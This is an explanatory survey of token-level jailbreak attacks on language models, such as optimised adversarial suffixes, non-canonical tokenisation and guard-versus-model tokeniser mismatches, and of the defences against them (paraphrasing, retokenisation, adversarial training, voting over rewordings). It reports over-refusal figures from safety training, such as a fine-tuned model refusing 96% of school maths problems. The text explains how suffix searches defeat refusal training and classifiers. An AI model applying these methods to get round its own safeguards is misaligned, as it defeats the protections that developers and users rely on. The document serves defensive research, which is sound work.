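# Paraphrasing, retokenisation and adversarial training as defences against token-level attacks on language models

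## How language models read text, and where a defender can act

A language model, which most people know as a chatbot, is a program that reads text in units called tokens and continues it one token at a time. Its developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and often add filters around it. Trying to get past these safeguards is called jailbreaking. Some attackers use argument or role play. Others use token-level manipulations, which don't depend on the meaning of the text. They append a string of gibberish, alter a few characters, or change how the text splits into tokens. Most defences against these manipulations come from earlier research on image recognition. A defender can reword the input, split it into different tokens, filter out or alter suspicious parts, or train the model on attacks.

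### One text, many token sequences

A token is a word, part of a word or a single character that the model reads as one symbol. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before it reaches the model. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the standard example of a method for building that vocabulary. It began in 1994 as a data-compression technique. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation systems, whose vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words left them unable to handle any other word.

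The procedure starts from single characters plus a marker for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and repeats. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with a dictionary of the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges give "r" with the end marker, then "lo", then "low", then "er" with the end marker. To tokenise a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the same merges. "Lower", which is not in the dictionary, becomes "low" and "er". The vocabulary consists of the starting characters plus one symbol per merge, so the developer has only the number of merges to choose. The translation systems of 2015 used 59,500 merges in one version and 89,500 in another.

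BPE keeps the intermediate pieces in its vocabulary after building larger ones from them, so the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "revolution" and a small vocabulary that holds all the single letters, the pieces "re", "ol" and "ution", and the whole word. The tokeniser returns the whole word as one token, but "re" + "v" + "ol" + "ution" spells the same word, and so do the ten single letters. This vocabulary allows nine such sequences. There are two ways to write each of "re", "ol" and "ution", which gives eight combinations, and the whole word is the ninth. Ten such words in a row would have nine to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion, and in general the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

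The canonical tokenisation is the one sequence that the tokeniser normally produces for a text. Every other sequence that spells the same text is non-canonical. In symbols, if decode(*t*) is the text that a token sequence *t* spells, the possible tokenisations of a text *x* form the set

T(*x*) = { *t* : decode(*t*) = *x* },

and the canonical one is the single member of that set that the tokeniser picks. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, state what one would want from a model: for any two members of T(*x*), roughly the same output. Ordinary training does nothing to secure this, since it shows the model canonical sequences almost exclusively.

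Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models with instruction training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, still largely understand non-canonical input in English. Raw models also grasp the meaning, but they treat the odd splits as misspellings, imitate them and drift into nonsense. Models do worse in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi fed randomly chosen non-canonical sequences to three instruction-trained models in 27 languages. Compared with canonical input, average performance fell by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. When all the text was split into single characters, the drops were 41%, 16% and 21%. So a model usually understands the gist of oddly split text, but its behaviour can still change.

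### From tokens to numbers

A language model processes tokens, not letters. It has a table with one row per token, and each row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The translation networks of Sennrich and colleagues used embeddings of 620 numbers. The model first looks up the row for each token in its input. A stack of layers then transforms the embeddings arithmetically into further lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. One of these tokens becomes the first token of the reply, and the calculation runs again for the second.

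The row for "revolution" has no built-in connection with the rows for "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". If the model treats the two spellings alike, it learned to do so in training. A safeguard learned in training relies on the same arithmetic, so it is not guaranteed to carry over from one spelling to the other.

Embeddings, unlike tokens, can also be changed by small amounts. If a number in an embedding changes from 0.31 to 0.32, the next layer can still use the result, although it may not match any token in the vocabulary. A developer who runs the model can create such an input, but a user can't type it.

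### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It gives the model no particular reason to turn a request down. Developers add refusal afterwards, and the simplest way is supervised fine-tuning: they collect requests, write the reply they want for each, and adjust the model so that it gives that reply a higher probability. For a request *x* and a desired reply with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training minimises

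−Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. Harmful requests get a refusal as the desired reply, harmless ones an answer. The share of refusals can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on work by Bianchi and colleagues from 2023, puts it at about 5% of the training pairs, which is often enough for safe replies to some 95% of toxic prompts.

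The balance between the two kinds of example matters a good deal for ordinary users. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

*L* = α · (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests with answers).

A larger α makes the model harder to attack but also more likely to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). The choice of harmless training examples also affects over-refusal. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 on data that included about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, its compliance on one set of harmful requests dropped from 86% to 1%, but its refusals on a set of school mathematics problems rose from none to 96%. They attribute this to the many harmless phrases in harmful training requests, such as "can you help me" and "create a video",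 which the model also learns to treat as cues to refuse. With 248 harmless examples built from such phrases, the model refused 1% of the mathematics problems and complied with 8% of the harmful requests.

Most commercial assistants go through more than supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *RISA* (2026) describes it, people rank alternative replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to increase the predicted reward. Newer methods skip the reward model and learn directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared one of these, ORPO, with plain supervised fine-tuning on three pretrained models. Before either kind of training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests disguised in several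 ways. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that to 34.3% and ORPO to 1.2%. On WildJailbreak, a harder set, compliance fell from 55.5% to 47.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 21.8% with ORPO. Both methods also made the model refuse more harmless requests, raising over-refusal from 6% to 60% with supervised fine-tuning and 34% with ORPO. ORPO needs paired replies, so it used a different training set, and some of the gap may come from the data. Even so, the same model can end up with very different defences depending on how it learned to refuse, and neither method came close to stopping every attack in WildJailbreak.

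*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found one reason for the weakness. It compared the output probabilities of Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training, and most of the difference lay in the first few tokens of the reply. Training had mainly taught the models to begin with words like "I cannot". Even a model without safety training will probably continue safely if its reply starts with such words. An attacker therefore needs to influence only a handful of output tokens.

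OpenAI has since moved away from training models only to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) concede that refusal-centred training is brittle when a prompt obscures what the user wants. The newer method trains the model based on the safety of its reply, and was introduced with GPT-5, according to OpenAI's announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. The model still learns this safeguard from examples.

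Deployed systems use other safeguards alongside learned refusal. A guard classifier is a second model that labels a request or a reply as harmful, and a moderation filter blocks forbidden content. The term "semantic check" covers any of these safeguards meant to act on a text's meaning.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

How well a defence works depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows all the internals of the model and its defences, a grey-box attacker knows some of them, and a black-box attacker knows none but can still send inputs and read the replies. NIST (2025), the US standards body, classifies attacks on machine learning along these lines. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical and justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, for example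 by searching for strings that get past a particular filter.

Researchers disagree about which attackers a defence should withstand. In image recognition, they have traditionally required robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, consider that too high a bar for language models, because companies keep the parameters of their leading models secret and anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing. This is a fair point about openly available models, but secrecy is not a strong protection for closed ones. Jain and colleagues note that attackers can craft strings on open models and use them against closed models.

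The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the unwanted behaviour. To decide whether an attempt had succeeded, Jain and colleagues followed the practice of the time and searched each reply for 29 stock phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". A reply with none of them counted as a success for the attacker. This test is crude, because incoherent babble counts as a successful attack and a fully compliant reply that mentions that the act is illegal counts as a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues instead had a guard model judge the replies to harmful prompts. Because papers judge success differently, their attack success rates are hard to compare, even where the model and the attack are the same.

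### Why text is not like images

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers make gross mistakes on pictures with alterations too small for a person to notice. These altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. They take little computation to find because pixel values lie on a continuous scale. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error, and then adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and sometimes a single step is enough.

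Jain and colleagues sort the defences from the following decade into three families. Detection is meant to recognise altered images and reject them. Attackers broke these defences even when the detector's parameters were secret, and a theoretical result by Tramèr suggests that a strong detector is about as hard to build as a robust classifier. Preprocessing is meant to remove the alteration before the image reaches the classifier. It often stalls the attacker's search, but an attacker who knows about the step can usually adjust the search to get round it. Some preprocessing defences remained unbroken in 2023, apparently because attacking them would have taken too much computing. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. It became known as the strongest of the three, although it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images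 and protects against only a narrow class of attacks. It is practical for images because a usable attack takes only one to five gradient calculations.

Text is harder to attack than images because an attacker cannot change a token such as "revolution" slightly and has to replace it with a different one. The gradient helps identify promising swaps, but it is calculated for tiny changes and is unreliable for whole-token swaps, so the attacker must try many candidates and keep the best. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. Jain and colleagues estimated that the leading attack requires five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on images.

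Attacks on text take a lot of computation, which makes them easier to frustrate, since anything that multiplies the attacker's work may put an attack out of reach. But it also makes adversarial training slower, because the defender has to generate the attacks to train on. Attackers on text, unlike attackers on images, don't need to make their changes invisible. Nobody looks over the prompts that people send to a chatbot, so the only limit on an added string is the length of input that the model accepts. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed measuring an attacker by computing budget, counted in evaluations of the model, instead of by the size of the change.

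### The test set-up of 2023

Jain and colleagues adapted all three families of defence to language models, and their paper gave later work a common point of reference. They tested the defences against greedy coordinate gradient, an attack that Zou and colleagues had published in July 2023. It combines gradient information with random search to find an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to a request so that the model complies. Jain and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, 500 search steps, and a budget of 513,000 model evaluations spread over their two main targets, the open models Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. Some tests also used Alpaca, Falcon, ChatGLM and MPT, all with six or seven billion parameters.

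The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark of short instructions to do something objectionable. Without any suffix, Vicuna complied with about 5% of them, Guanaco with 31% and Alpaca with 95%. A defence that only removes the effect of the suffix cannot be expected to reduce compliance below these rates, so it could do little for Alpaca, which rarely refused even without an attack.

They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a set of general user instructions. Another language model compares each reply with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. Without defences, Vicuna scored 54.4 and Guanaco 53.2. The score reflects how one model rates replies to fairly ordinary requests, so it would miss worse performance on, say, long documents or program code. These models were also small and had light safety training. Their scores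 are now out of date, but the test design is still used.

### Where a defender can act

An input passes through several hands before a reply comes out, and a defender can step in at three of them.

A defender can act first by inspecting the text with a filter, which either passes it on unchanged or blocks it. The filter can check for harmful content, or for signs of tampering such as high perplexity (a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text). Harmless users are affected only when the filter raises a false alarm, but then they may get no answer.

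The defender can also rewrite the input. In a paraphrasing defence, a language model rewords the request before it reaches the protected model, hoping to preserve the meaning while disrupting any finely tuned string of tokens. Retokenisation is milder because it keeps the text and changes only how it is split into tokens. One method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips a given share of the tokeniser's merge steps, which leaves words in smaller pieces. Applying either defence to all traffic changes every user's input, including the great majority of inputs that contain no attack.

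Finally, a defender can change the model itself. Adversarial training adjusts the model's parameters on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly. These attacks can alter the tokens, their embeddings or activations deeper in the model. Steger and colleagues use a related method, training on randomly split text. The extra work happens during training, so the model still answers at its normal speed, but the developer needs access to the parameters and must retrain the model if a new kind of attack appears.

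A defender can also check the finished reply. Once the model has written a first answer, *RISA* uses rules and a probe of the model's hidden states to decide whether to keep it, replace it with a refusal or generate a new one. Defences on the input side can be combined too. Jain and colleagues thought paraphrasing was most realistic when applied only to prompts that a filter had flagged as suspect, so that a harmless prompt flagged by mistake would still get a decent answer.

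## Why changes to tokens get past checks on meaning

Whether a defence works depends on how the attack gets past the safeguards. An attacker can search for a string that makes the model start to comply, split a request into tokens that safety training never covered, or exploit a difference between a guard classifier and the model it protects. All three methods preserve the request's meaning.

### Strings found by search

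To find an adversarial suffix, the attacker usually starts by choosing an opening for the reply, such as a sentence that agrees to help. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, write down the aim that most suffix attacks share. For a request *Q* and a desired opening with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the attacker looks for the suffix *S* that minimises

−Σ log p(*a*ᵢ | *Q*, *S*, *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁),

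where p is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. This is the formula for supervised fine-tuning, used the other way round. The developer keeps the text fixed and adjusts the model's parameters until a refusal becomes likely. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the suffix until a compliant opening becomes likely. The opening is often enough, because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

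Nothing in the formula requires *S* to mean anything, and Du and colleagues point out that a working suffix need not resemble human language. Safety training mostly uses requests in ordinary language. The search is free to leave that territory, and it tends to end up with strings unlike anything in the training examples, where the model has had no practice in refusing. (These strings are usually very improbable as text, which gives filters something to detect.)

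Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which gives more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The 513,000 model evaluations that Jain and colleagues allowed would cover less than one in 10⁹⁴ of them. Their suffixes still made Vicuna comply with 79% of harmful requests and Guanaco with 96%, according to a crude test for refusal phrases. A search that tries so few candidates can only succeed because the gradient guides it, and probably also because many different strings work. Blocking known suffixes is therefore of little use, because the attacker can run the search again from another random start and get a new one.

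The search handles tokens, but someone using a chatbot can only send text, which helps the defender. If the suffix's tokens change when converted to text and back, the model receives a different input from the one the attacker tested. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for research on such attacks, includes a check for this. Earlier programs tokenised the suffix on its own, so they missed cases where its first or last token merges with the neighbouring text. Over 3,000 attack runs with 750,000 candidates, the new check caught 2% more unusable strings than the old ones, and these turned up in 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to the tokenisation, it raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same requests and search algorithm. Small tokenisation errors can evidently spoil an attack, so some older tests made models look safer than they were.

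### Why a suffix can work on other requests and other models

Using a suffix from an open model against a closed one is called transfer, and its success rate varies a lot. The suffixes that Jain and colleagues found on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 70% of requests to Falcon, 12% to MPT and 4% to ChatGLM. These figures include any requests that the models would have answered without a suffix.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict transfer. They used Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and two models from 2023, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each of the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, they generated 100 suffixes per model from different random starts. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model.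 A larger Llama model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

Their measures build on a finding by Arditi and colleagues from 2024. Take a model's average activations for a set of harmful requests and subtract its average activations for harmless ones. The result is a list of numbers *v*, the refusal direction. Adding *v* to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. If *a*(*Q*) stands for the activations at the end of request *Q*, the dot product *a*(*Q*) · *v* measures how strongly the request triggers refusal. Ball and colleagues call this refusal connectivity. The push of a suffix is the amount by which it lowers that value:

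push = *a*(*Q*) · *v* − *a*(*Q* + *S*) · *v*.

A suffix can also change the activations in directions orthogonal to *v*. The orthogonal shift is the size of that change.

They fitted a logistic regression that uses these three quantities to predict whether a suffix works on a new request to the same model. A coefficient *b* means that a rise of one standard deviation in that quantity multiplies the odds of success by *e* to the power *b* when the other two are at their averages.

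| Predictor | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push of the suffix | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

A stronger push raises the attacker's odds of success on all four models, by a factor of about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2. Requests that trigger refusal strongly are harder to attack, especially on Vicuna. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, which is positive on some models and negative on others. Together, the three quantities and their interactions account for 69% of the variation on Qwen but 19% on Llama 3.2.

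In a separate regression, Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transfer slightly better between requests with similar meanings, but similarity never explained more than 5% of the variation. Suffixes also sometimes failed on the request they were created for and worked on others. A suffix therefore works less by responding to a particular request than by pushing the model away from refusal in general.

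This explanation is limited because Ball and colleagues measure the push inside the target model after adding the suffix, and a model whose refusal signal has just dropped is, almost by definition, less likely to refuse. Nobody can measure the push from the text alone. To test whether the push causes success, they changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to also favour a larger push. The success rate over 40,000 pairs of request and suffix rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. The increase supports the explanation, but the low rates also show that suffixes seldom transfer on that model.

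Suffixes transferred more often from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. The push again predicted success on Qwen, but too few suffixes succeeded in the other direction to analyse. If this pattern holds more widely, suffixes from robust open models are a greater threat to closed models than suffixes from weak ones. Suffixes transferred even though the two models have different vocabularies, so a different tokeniser doesn't by itself protect a model from them.

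### The same text in different tokens

An attacker can also leave the text alone and change how it splits into tokens. This is useful only if the model still understands the request, and Zheng and colleagues give the best evidence that it does. They tested three instruction-trained models on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and general instructions. They split the text either at random, choosing among all splits finer than the canonical one, or into single characters. With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. With single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Performance generally fell as the pieces got smaller, and the models that did best with the canonical split also lost the least.

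Two small tests show that the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, like a raw model, takes an oddly split word for a misspelling. When asked to repeat such a word and correct any typos, it gave the right word 92% of the time. But when asked which of two words was misspelt, with one truly misspelt and the other correct but oddly split, it was right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

A model can still understand text when its tokens change because training gives it many occasions to learn how tokens are spelt. For example, Zheng and colleagues note that the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps "dictionary" as one token but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". These words share no tokens, but a model that learns how tokens are spelt can relate them, and such cases are common in a large body of text. Instruction training then adds the ability to reply fluently.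 When Zheng and colleagues repeated this training on a small Llama model, 79% of the words in its replies to character-level input were common English words. The model learns to write a proper answer however garbled the request looks, because markers separate the user's turn from the reply. Without those markers, the share of common English words fell to 7%.

None of the 20 benchmarks tests refusal, and there are good reasons to expect refusal to be more fragile. Models learn it from a much smaller and cleaner set of examples, nearly all in canonical form. In 2025, Geh and colleagues broke safety training by searching among the possible token splits of an unchanged text. According to Steger and colleagues, Geh's group blamed this kind of narrow training for the weakness. The model's ability to answer garbled requests makes things worse, because it can still reply fluently when refusal fails.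 Refusal is also close to a yes-or-no decision. A 10% drop in the accuracy of a model's answers is a nuisance, but a small weakening of the refusal signal may be enough to replace "I cannot" with "Sure", and the rest of the reply follows from there. This last point is a conjecture, since neither Zheng's nor Ball's group measured the refusal direction on oddly split text.

### When the guard and the model split text differently

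A guard classifier and the model it protects often have different tokenisers, so an altered spelling can affect them differently. The small vocabulary from the earlier example, which contains the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", turns "revolution" into one token. Doubling the "i" gives "revolutiion", which becomes nine tokens: "re", "v", "ol" and six single letters. A tokeniser that has the pieces "revolut" and "ion" would need only three tokens for the same misspelling and would keep most of the word in one piece. If the guard uses the first tokeniser and the model the second, the guard may no longer recognise a word that the model still interprets correctly.

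According to *Broken-Token* (2025), a paper on detecting disguised prompts, guardrails often miss harmful content that the protected model can still interpret. This is probably partly because guards are much smaller than the models they protect. PromptGuard 2, a classifier for jailbreak attempts introduced in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), comes in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters, while the protected models usually have billions. If stronger models cope better with words split in unusual ways, as Zheng and colleagues found for the three they tested, a small guard is poorly suited to protecting a strong model. PromptGuard 2's developers hardened its tokenisation step against broken-up words and manipulated spaces.

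The mismatch can also help the defender. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, optimised 20-token suffixes against a safety classifier based on the DeBERTa model. In 49 of 100 attempts, the classifier scored the final prompt as safe, though it had scored two of these 49 as safe before the attack. Leong then ran the 49 prompts through other classifiers and raised an alarm whenever their scores differed unusually strongly from DeBERTa's. Comparison with Llama Guard 3 caught 37 of the 49, and comparison with another classifier, Text-Moderation, caught 46. Only one prompt got past both. When random tokens replaced the optimised suffix, the comparison with Llama Guard raised an alarm on just 6 of 49 prompts, so it was detecting more than gibberish.

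There is little evidence that differences between tokenisers explain why other classifiers exposed the attacks. Text-Moderation, which exposed the most, belongs to the same model family as the DeBERTa classifier, and models in one family usually share a tokeniser. Leong found no clear effect of family and did not identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that the search only had to fool one classifier. When the attacker knew about a second classifier from the same family and optimised against both, 11 of 20 prompts got past both.

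### Which defence should stop which attack

A suffix search scores one exact sequence of tokens. If a paraphraser replaces that sequence with ordinary words, the model receives an input that the attacker never tested, and the attack should usually fail. But suffixes carry over between requests with quite different meanings, so a paraphraser that rewords the request and copies the gibberish after it would leave much of the attack intact. Rewording the request does have some effect. Ball and colleagues had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways and found that versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to attack. The correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, however, so a defender would gain little by choosing the wording carefully.

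Against attacks that change only the split, there is an exact remedy. Let encode(*x*) be the canonical tokenisation of a text *x*. Whatever token sequence *t* arrives, the defender can turn it into text and tokenise it again:

encode(decode(*t*)) = encode(*x*) for every *t* in T(*x*).

Re-encoding always produces the canonical sequence, so it removes the attacker's choice of split. A service that accepts only text does this anyway, but the step matters where outsiders can submit tokens directly. It has almost no downside for ordinary users, except those who use unusual splits on purpose. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% by grouping the digits in threes from the right, and re-encoding would undo that gain.

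Re-encoding does not undo altered spellings, because "revolutiion" is a different text from "revolution" and is still split into nine tokens. Spelling correction or paraphrasing can repair the word, but the guard must then inspect the repaired version. If the guard receives the original and only the main model receives the correction, the defence makes the mismatch worse.

Re-encoding also leaves an optimised suffix untouched if the attacker sent it as text, since its tokens are already canonical. Splitting the input at random would break up the suffix, but the model would then receive the whole request in non-canonical form, where its refusals are less reliable. A defender who randomises the splits to stop one attack may therefore make another easier.

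Attacks made of ordinary persuasive language should survive both rewording and re-encoding. An argument or a role play doesn't depend on particular tokens, and a paraphraser that preserves meaning well will preserve the argument too. Semantic checks are the right defence against such attacks, and they can work well. Leong had GPT-5.1 rewrite 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, giving it the DeBERTa classifier's score after every attempt. Only one of the 30 got through. The attacker had a reduced budget and faced a single classifier, so this result may overstate how well the defence works. Still, optimised suffixes had changed the same classifier's verdict from unsafe to safe on 47 of 100 prompts.

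## Paraphrasing the input

In a paraphrasing defence, a second language model, the paraphraser, rewords the user's text, and the protected model receives only the reworded version. If *P* is the paraphraser and *M* the protected model, the reply to an input *x* is *M*(*P*(*x*)) instead of *M*(*x*). Jain and colleagues based this defence on image filters that run each picture through a generative model and pass on the reconstruction.

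A request survives rewording because many sentences can express it. An adversarial suffix has no synonyms, so it reaches the protected model intact only if the paraphraser copies every token. If a paraphraser copied each token of a 20-token suffix with a probability of 90%, the whole suffix would survive with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 50% per token, the chance would be about one in a million. These figures may overstate the protection, since a damaged suffix may still have some effect.

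### The test of 2023

Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) as the paraphraser, with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences". They limited the rewording to 100 tokens and set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to 0.7. At that setting the same input produces different rewordings on different occasions. The attack success rates were as follows:

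| Protected model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. On Vicuna, it also never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

Paraphrasing did little for Alpaca, as expected, because the model had learned hardly any refusals. Its attack success rate did fall to 88%, below the rate without a suffix, but according to Jain and colleagues this was because ChatGPT, the paraphraser, sometimes recognised a request as harmful and apologised instead of rewording it. The attacker therefore has to get past the paraphraser's safety training as well as the model's own. This extra check is useful, but a guard classifier would provide it more directly.

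ChatGPT left out the suffix in most cases, but other paraphrasers may not. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 prompts with suffixes and read the results. Vicuna dropped the suffix in only 17 cases. In the other 83, it turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as to answer as a poem, as program code or in a cheerful tone. Hand-written jailbreaks often include such instructions.

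To test whether Vicuna had made these meanings up, Ji and colleagues showed human judges a harmful reply and two rewordings of the same request with different suffixes, and asked which had led to the reply. The judges were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So some suffixes seem to carry a meaning for the model, and a paraphraser that looks for meaning can preserve it. The attack still usually fails, because the readable version lacks the exact tokens that made the suffix effective.

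The main weakness of the defence is that the paraphraser is also a language model, so an attacker can search for inputs that control its output. With full access to Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues made it repeat all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They give only one example, and the string was half as long as the suffixes in their main test, but it shows that a white-box attacker can defeat the defence.

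An attacker who knows neither the paraphraser nor its instruction would have to prepare the adversarial string on another model and hope that it transfers. Jain and colleagues expected this to be harder than attacking a known paraphraser but did not test it. The attack would probably be easier if the developer used a popular open model with an obvious instruction.

### What ordinary users lose

When Jain and colleagues paraphrased harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. They suspected some of the loss came from ChatGPT, their paraphraser, occasionally answering an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its input and thanked the user for the information. GPT-4o had a similar problem in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), where it kept returning a sentence about its training cut-off until the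 researchers rewrote its instruction.

Rewording does the most harm where exact wording matters. A user who wants a paragraph proofread gets little help if the paraphraser has already corrected the mistakes. Paraphrasing can also break a program by renaming a variable, and a reworded quotation is no longer verbatim. A paraphraser limited to 100 tokens has to condense or cut any longer input, while one without a limit has to rewrite the whole document before the protected model can start. Jain and colleagues also expected larger losses for prompts that include worked examples for the model to imitate.

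Later measurements confirm that the loss depends on the task. Ji and colleagues tested plain paraphrasing on Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. Scores fell by 11 to 17% on AlpacaEval and by 33 to 36% on InstructionFollow, a set of 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as replying in lower case only.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found a drop of only 2 to 3% on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates replies to 80 prompts from 1 to 10. The difference is probably due to the scoring. A good answer to a slightly altered question still earns a high rating, but if the rewording loses a requirement, the model can meet it only by luck. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a slightly higher text-quality score for Gemini with paraphrasing (0.305) than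 without it (0.287).

The extra model call adds little time, at least for short prompts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, paraphrasing raised Vicuna-13B's average time on an MT-Bench prompt from 41.6 to 45.4 seconds. For prompts with an adversarial suffix, it reduced the average from 53.8 to 31.7 seconds, presumably because a refusal is shorter than a harmful answer. A developer can spare most users this delay by paraphrasing only suspicious prompts, such as those with high perplexity.

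### Voting over several rewordings

A single paraphrase can go wrong by chance, so SemanticSmooth, the defence that Ji and colleagues propose, makes several altered copies of each prompt and runs the model on each one. A judge then labels each reply as an answer or a refusal, and the user receives a randomly chosen reply from the larger group.

The model can change the copies in seven ways: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating the prompt into French, summarising it, paraphrasing it or reformatting it. Summarising removes the most from an attack, but also from a harmless prompt. Spelling correction leaves harmless prompts nearly intact but does little against a fluent jailbreak.

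Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the alterations for each prompt. They rewarded it when the language model refused an attacked prompt or answered a harmless one correctly. The trained network mostly chose to summarise or reformat attacked prompts, and to correct the spelling or change the tense of harmless ones.

They tested the defence on 50 harmful requests, so one request makes a difference of two percentage points. Besides adversarial suffixes, they used two attacks that produce readable prompts. In PAIR, one language model tries to talk another into complying, and AutoDAN automatically refines jailbreaks that people have written. These are the results for Vicuna-13B, with attacks prepared against the unprotected model:

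| Defence | Suffix success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | InstructionFollow score | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8 | 72.2 |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Vote, alterations chosen at random | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7 | 68.2 |
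| Vote, alterations chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2 | 84.4 |

Voting over paraphrases stopped no more of the readable attacks than a single paraphrase did. A vote helps when most copies defeat the attack and a few let it through by chance. If each of five copies independently had a 30% chance of letting an attack through, a majority would do so only 16% of the time, but if the chance were 70%, a majority would do so 84% of the time. The copies of a persuasive prompt also aren't independent, because a story that still works after one rewording will probably work after the next. The improvement in the last row comes mostly from choosing suitable alterations.

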